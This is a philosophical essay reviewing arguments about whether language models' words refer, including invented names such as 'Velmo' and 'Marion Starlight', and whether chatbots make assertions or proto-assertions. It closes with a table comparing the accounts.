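In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer to something because of how a community uses it. They build on Kripke's point that people can borrow a name while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. In one of their examples, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words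 in a model's training text also have a history of use.

Kripke, however, thought that history alone was not enough. Someone who learns a name must also intend it to refer to the same thing as it did for the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen call this intention "lightweight" and say that models may or may not have it.

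Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours and tries to do without the intention. Koch notes that Kripke's condition has a weaker reading, on which a speaker need only not intend to use the name differently. A system with no intentions would satisfy this automatically, but so would a random letter generator that happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", and Koch doesn't count its output as English. Something must connect a model's use of a name with earlier uses. An intention usually does this in people, and Koch thinks a model's design does it instead, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do.

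In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler objects to this step, arguing that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in works of philosophy without caring what the philosophers meant. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is a weak source. And training on word statistics can still produce internal states that track what the words are about, as the Golden Gate Bridge state in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to.

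Wheeler still thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true ones. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but if it is working properly, the sentence is true. Wheeler also imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's software sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL". The name refers to whichever of them filled in the form that the software took it from, even though nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

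Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for views on which the meaning of a model's text depends on its designers' purposes. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's text meant anything. Someone who holds such a view could accept this result, but would have to explain why identical sentences from identical networks differ in meaning.

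In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning: the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and the language itself. Human speech draws on both, but a model's output draws only on the language. On this view, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words lack something, but wrong to conclude that the words mean nothing.

Ambiguity is harder for these views, because a community uses many words in more than one way. Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a bank's model that tells one of them his credit score. If the name referred to whichever Muhammad the training text mentioned most, the sentence might be about a famous boxer. If the model takes the name from the customer's record, that connection can determine whom the sentence is about. But no such record determines who wore the red glasses in a story that a model has just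 made up.

### The library view and new names

Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models with photocopiers is part of a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a model is something like a library, with no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own, and its text gets its meaning from human text.

Most of what a model writes is new, however, so they have to explain how a new sentence can inherit a meaning. They first consider a program that copies single words at random from its data. Each copied "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by luck. They then consider a program that replaces the name in a human sentence with another name from its data. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but which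 has a meaning because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence.

Preserving grammar is not always enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text would produce intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

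Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an imaginary language, English*, which has English grammar but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote texts with the same statistics as ours, a network trained on them would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and they agree that photocopies have meaning, so the example can't by itself show that a process fails to preserve meaning. More importantly, whoever wrote a photocopied page has already settled what each "bat" and "she" stands for, whereas nobody has done this for a new sentence from a model.

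Invented names are a more serious problem for the library view, as in Lederman and Mahowald's example of a model that names the parts of a picture it has drawn with typed characters. Suppose it draws this castle:

```
   /\
  /  \
  |  |    __
  |  |___|  |
  |_________|
```

The model calls the pointed tower "Velmo" and the flat one "Trask", and then writes, "Velmo is taller than Trask." This seems to be a true statement about the towers. But the pointed tower didn't exist until the model drew it, so the model had no original use of "Velmo" to copy.

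Someone who thinks that the model has no intentions could look for a person's intention to do the work. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated responses in post-training might have aligned the model's words with human aims. But a base model could probably do the task too.
- The designers might have intended its words to refer, as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to. This leads back to the two teams with identical models.
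- The user might have intended "Velmo" to stand for whatever the model's description fits. But a random process could have typed the same request, and the name would still seem to refer to the tower.
- A reader might give the name its reference by interpreting it. They consider this the most promising reply, but it may count too much as language. If a species of frog came to croak something like "rain" before wet nights, people could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak would not be an English word.

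The problem disappears if the model intended "Velmo" to stand for the pointed tower, which is how people introduce names. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the case as some evidence that models have intentions, particularly for interpretationists.

The evidence is limited, because Kripke also allowed people to introduce a name by a description. If the model writes "I'll call the pointed tower Velmo", the words "the pointed tower" have a history of use, and only one thing in the drawing fits them. A defender of the library view could say that the new name gets its reference from the description. She would still have to explain how a sentence can introduce a name if nobody is using it to do so. She could also deny that "Velmo" refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this option.

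Their other example has no such description to rely on. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but Saint-Just served on the same committee and died on the same day. If the facts given so far fit more than one person, an intention would have to determine which of them the name refers to. The twenty-questions experiments suggest that a model without private notes may not have chosen one person, and might name different people if someone regenerated the end of the conversation.

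### Whether a model asserts anything

A sentence can have meaning without anyone asserting it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone utters a meaningful sentence without claiming that it is true.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots might make assertions. First, developers adjust chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them because they are, so informing people is arguably part of what their outputs are for. Second, people complain when a chatbot makes up a fact in an answer, but not when it makes one up in a short story they asked for, which suggests that chatbots do different things with words and that only the answer presents something as true. Third, chatbots usually defend what they have written when challenged, and withdraw it if they can't.

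Williams and Bayne weigh this against the objections that chatbots lack the understanding, the beliefs and intentions, the grasp of other minds, or the relation to norms that assertion requires. They think these objections are too serious to dismiss, so they look for a position between saying that chatbots make assertions and saying that they don't.

One such position is that chatbots speak for somebody else. Philip Nickel compared a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's. The comparison works well for a police department that uses software to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine. It is less clear whose assertion it is when a general chatbot tells a student about photosynthesis, since no person chose or approved the sentence.

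Williams and Bayne also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out a script, and treating a chatbot as one of these makes it comparable to a talking clock. Others, such as a spokesperson who answers questions freely, make their own assertions about what their employer thinks. A chatbot of this second kind would need the capacities that the objections say it lacks.

Mallory (2023) holds instead that a chatbot's assertions are fictional. Users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker, as children might use a cardboard box as a fire engine. The users do the pretending, unlike on the role-play view. They can still learn from the game, much as people learn from measuring instruments. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. They think a chatbot is closer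 than a calculator to being a speaker.

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "Zoo!" She has a limited understanding of the word and little idea of what her listener knows, and nobody would hold her to what she said as they would an adult. It seems wrong to say that she has asserted that she went to the zoo, but also wrong to say that she has only made a noise. Williams and Bayne call her utterance a proto-assertion, which has some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part.

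Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of features. A chatbot trained only on text may partly understand "red", as a blind person can. It may also have states somewhat like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the activations of two LLaMA models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne also point to function vectors, which guide action in some of the ways intentions do.

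Green and Michel hold that promising, asserting and betting are all-or-nothing. This is certainly true of betting. But a practice may need a yes-or-no rule even if the abilities behind it develop slowly, just as a law or custom can set adulthood at eighteen although people mature gradually. Proto-assertion describes those abilities well, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to treat a particular answer as a claim.

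### Being held to one's words

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail to assert for a different reason. In *AI assertion*, they argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A base model fails the first test, since its outputs function only as likely text. Suitable post-training can give outputs a descriptive function, so the second test matters more for assistants. As Williams and Bayne explain it, this test has three parts:

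1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and human ratings shape models during post-training, so some chatbots may pass the first two parts. Butlin and Viebahn argue that these chatbots fail the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody can punish it, because nothing is bad for it. They suggest that losing credibility could harm a system's interests only if the system were conscious or cared about something.

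This requirement must apply to speakers in general, not to each occasion, because a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert that he hid the money. If a toddler can proto-assert even though losing credibility isn't really bad for her, the third condition may separate full from partial assertion, as Williams and Bayne propose. They recognise that the thermometer might then also count as a proto-asserter. It has far fewer of the relevant features, though, since it can't explain or defend a reading.

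Accountability matters more for promises than for recommendations. If the assistant writes "The seven o'clock flight would suit you best", the recommendation is complete once the traveller has a reason to consider that flight, and nobody has to do anything later. "I'll look for an evening flight" commits someone to a search. Unless something carries that commitment into later conversations, there is nobody to keep the promise or apologise for breaking it. The travel company could take on the promise by agreeing to honour whatever its assistant offers, and the proxy account would then fit well.

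In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes two abilities that these cases tend to conflate. A system is norm-sensitive if it adjusts to the rules of conversation. For example, a model asked what Paris is known for mentions the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and describes a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. A speaker is norm-responsible if she also treats what she has said as her own commitment. Leighton thinks current models are only norm-sensitive, because a model that accepts a correction may repeat the mistake in the next conversation, and a model that reaches opposite conclusions in two conversations has no tendency to reconcile them. In Leighton's view, longer reasoning and stored memories don't change this, because a system can retrieve an old statement without treating it as binding.

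Some of this evidence, like Keshet's example of contradictory texts about promises, may show only that separate instances lack a shared record. A better test would be to give an agent its own earlier claim together with evidence against it, and check whether the agent withdraws the claim and revises the plans that relied on it.

Leighton concludes that responsibility for a model's words returns to the people who develop, deploy and use it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in which no person is properly responsible. The chatbot itself then seems the best candidate for responsibility, so either chatbots do not speak at all, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

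### "The capital of France is Paris"

Leighton thinks that much of this disagreement comes from people's theories of meaning rather than from disputes about what models do. On any of these theories, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" plays a part in reasoning, since it supports "Paris is in France" and excludes "Lyon is the capital". The theories differ on what else the sentence needs to have meaning, so they lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot answer. But Leighton is only partly right, because people also dispute whether models have anything like intentions, and experiments are relevant to that question.

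| Account | Do the words mean that Paris is the capital? | Does anyone assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, the reader supplies the meaning | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Yes, the names refer as they do in the community or the training text | Left open |
| Wheeler | Yes, because designers built the model to give true answers | Irrelevant to whether the sentence is true |
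| Library view | Yes, the meaning comes from human text | Not the model |
| Proxy assertion | Yes | The company, if it stands behind the answer |
| Mallory | Only within the make-believe | Only within the make-believe |
| Butlin and Viebahn | The sentence can have the function of describing France | No, because the model has nothing to lose |
| Williams and Bayne | Yes, and the model may partly understand them | The model proto-asserts it |
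| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes, the model does |
| Leighton | They have a role in reasoning, but whether they are about France depends on the theory | No responsible speaker does |

The differences between these views would matter more if the model had answered "Lyon". For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nobody would have said anything false, although a reader who trusted the answer would have formed a false belief. For Wheeler, the sentence would be false, and the model would have failed at its job as a faulty thermostat does. For Cappelen and Dever, the model would have made a false claim. A user who lost a quiz by repeating the answer could blame the model only if it were the kind of thing that can be responsible for what it says.
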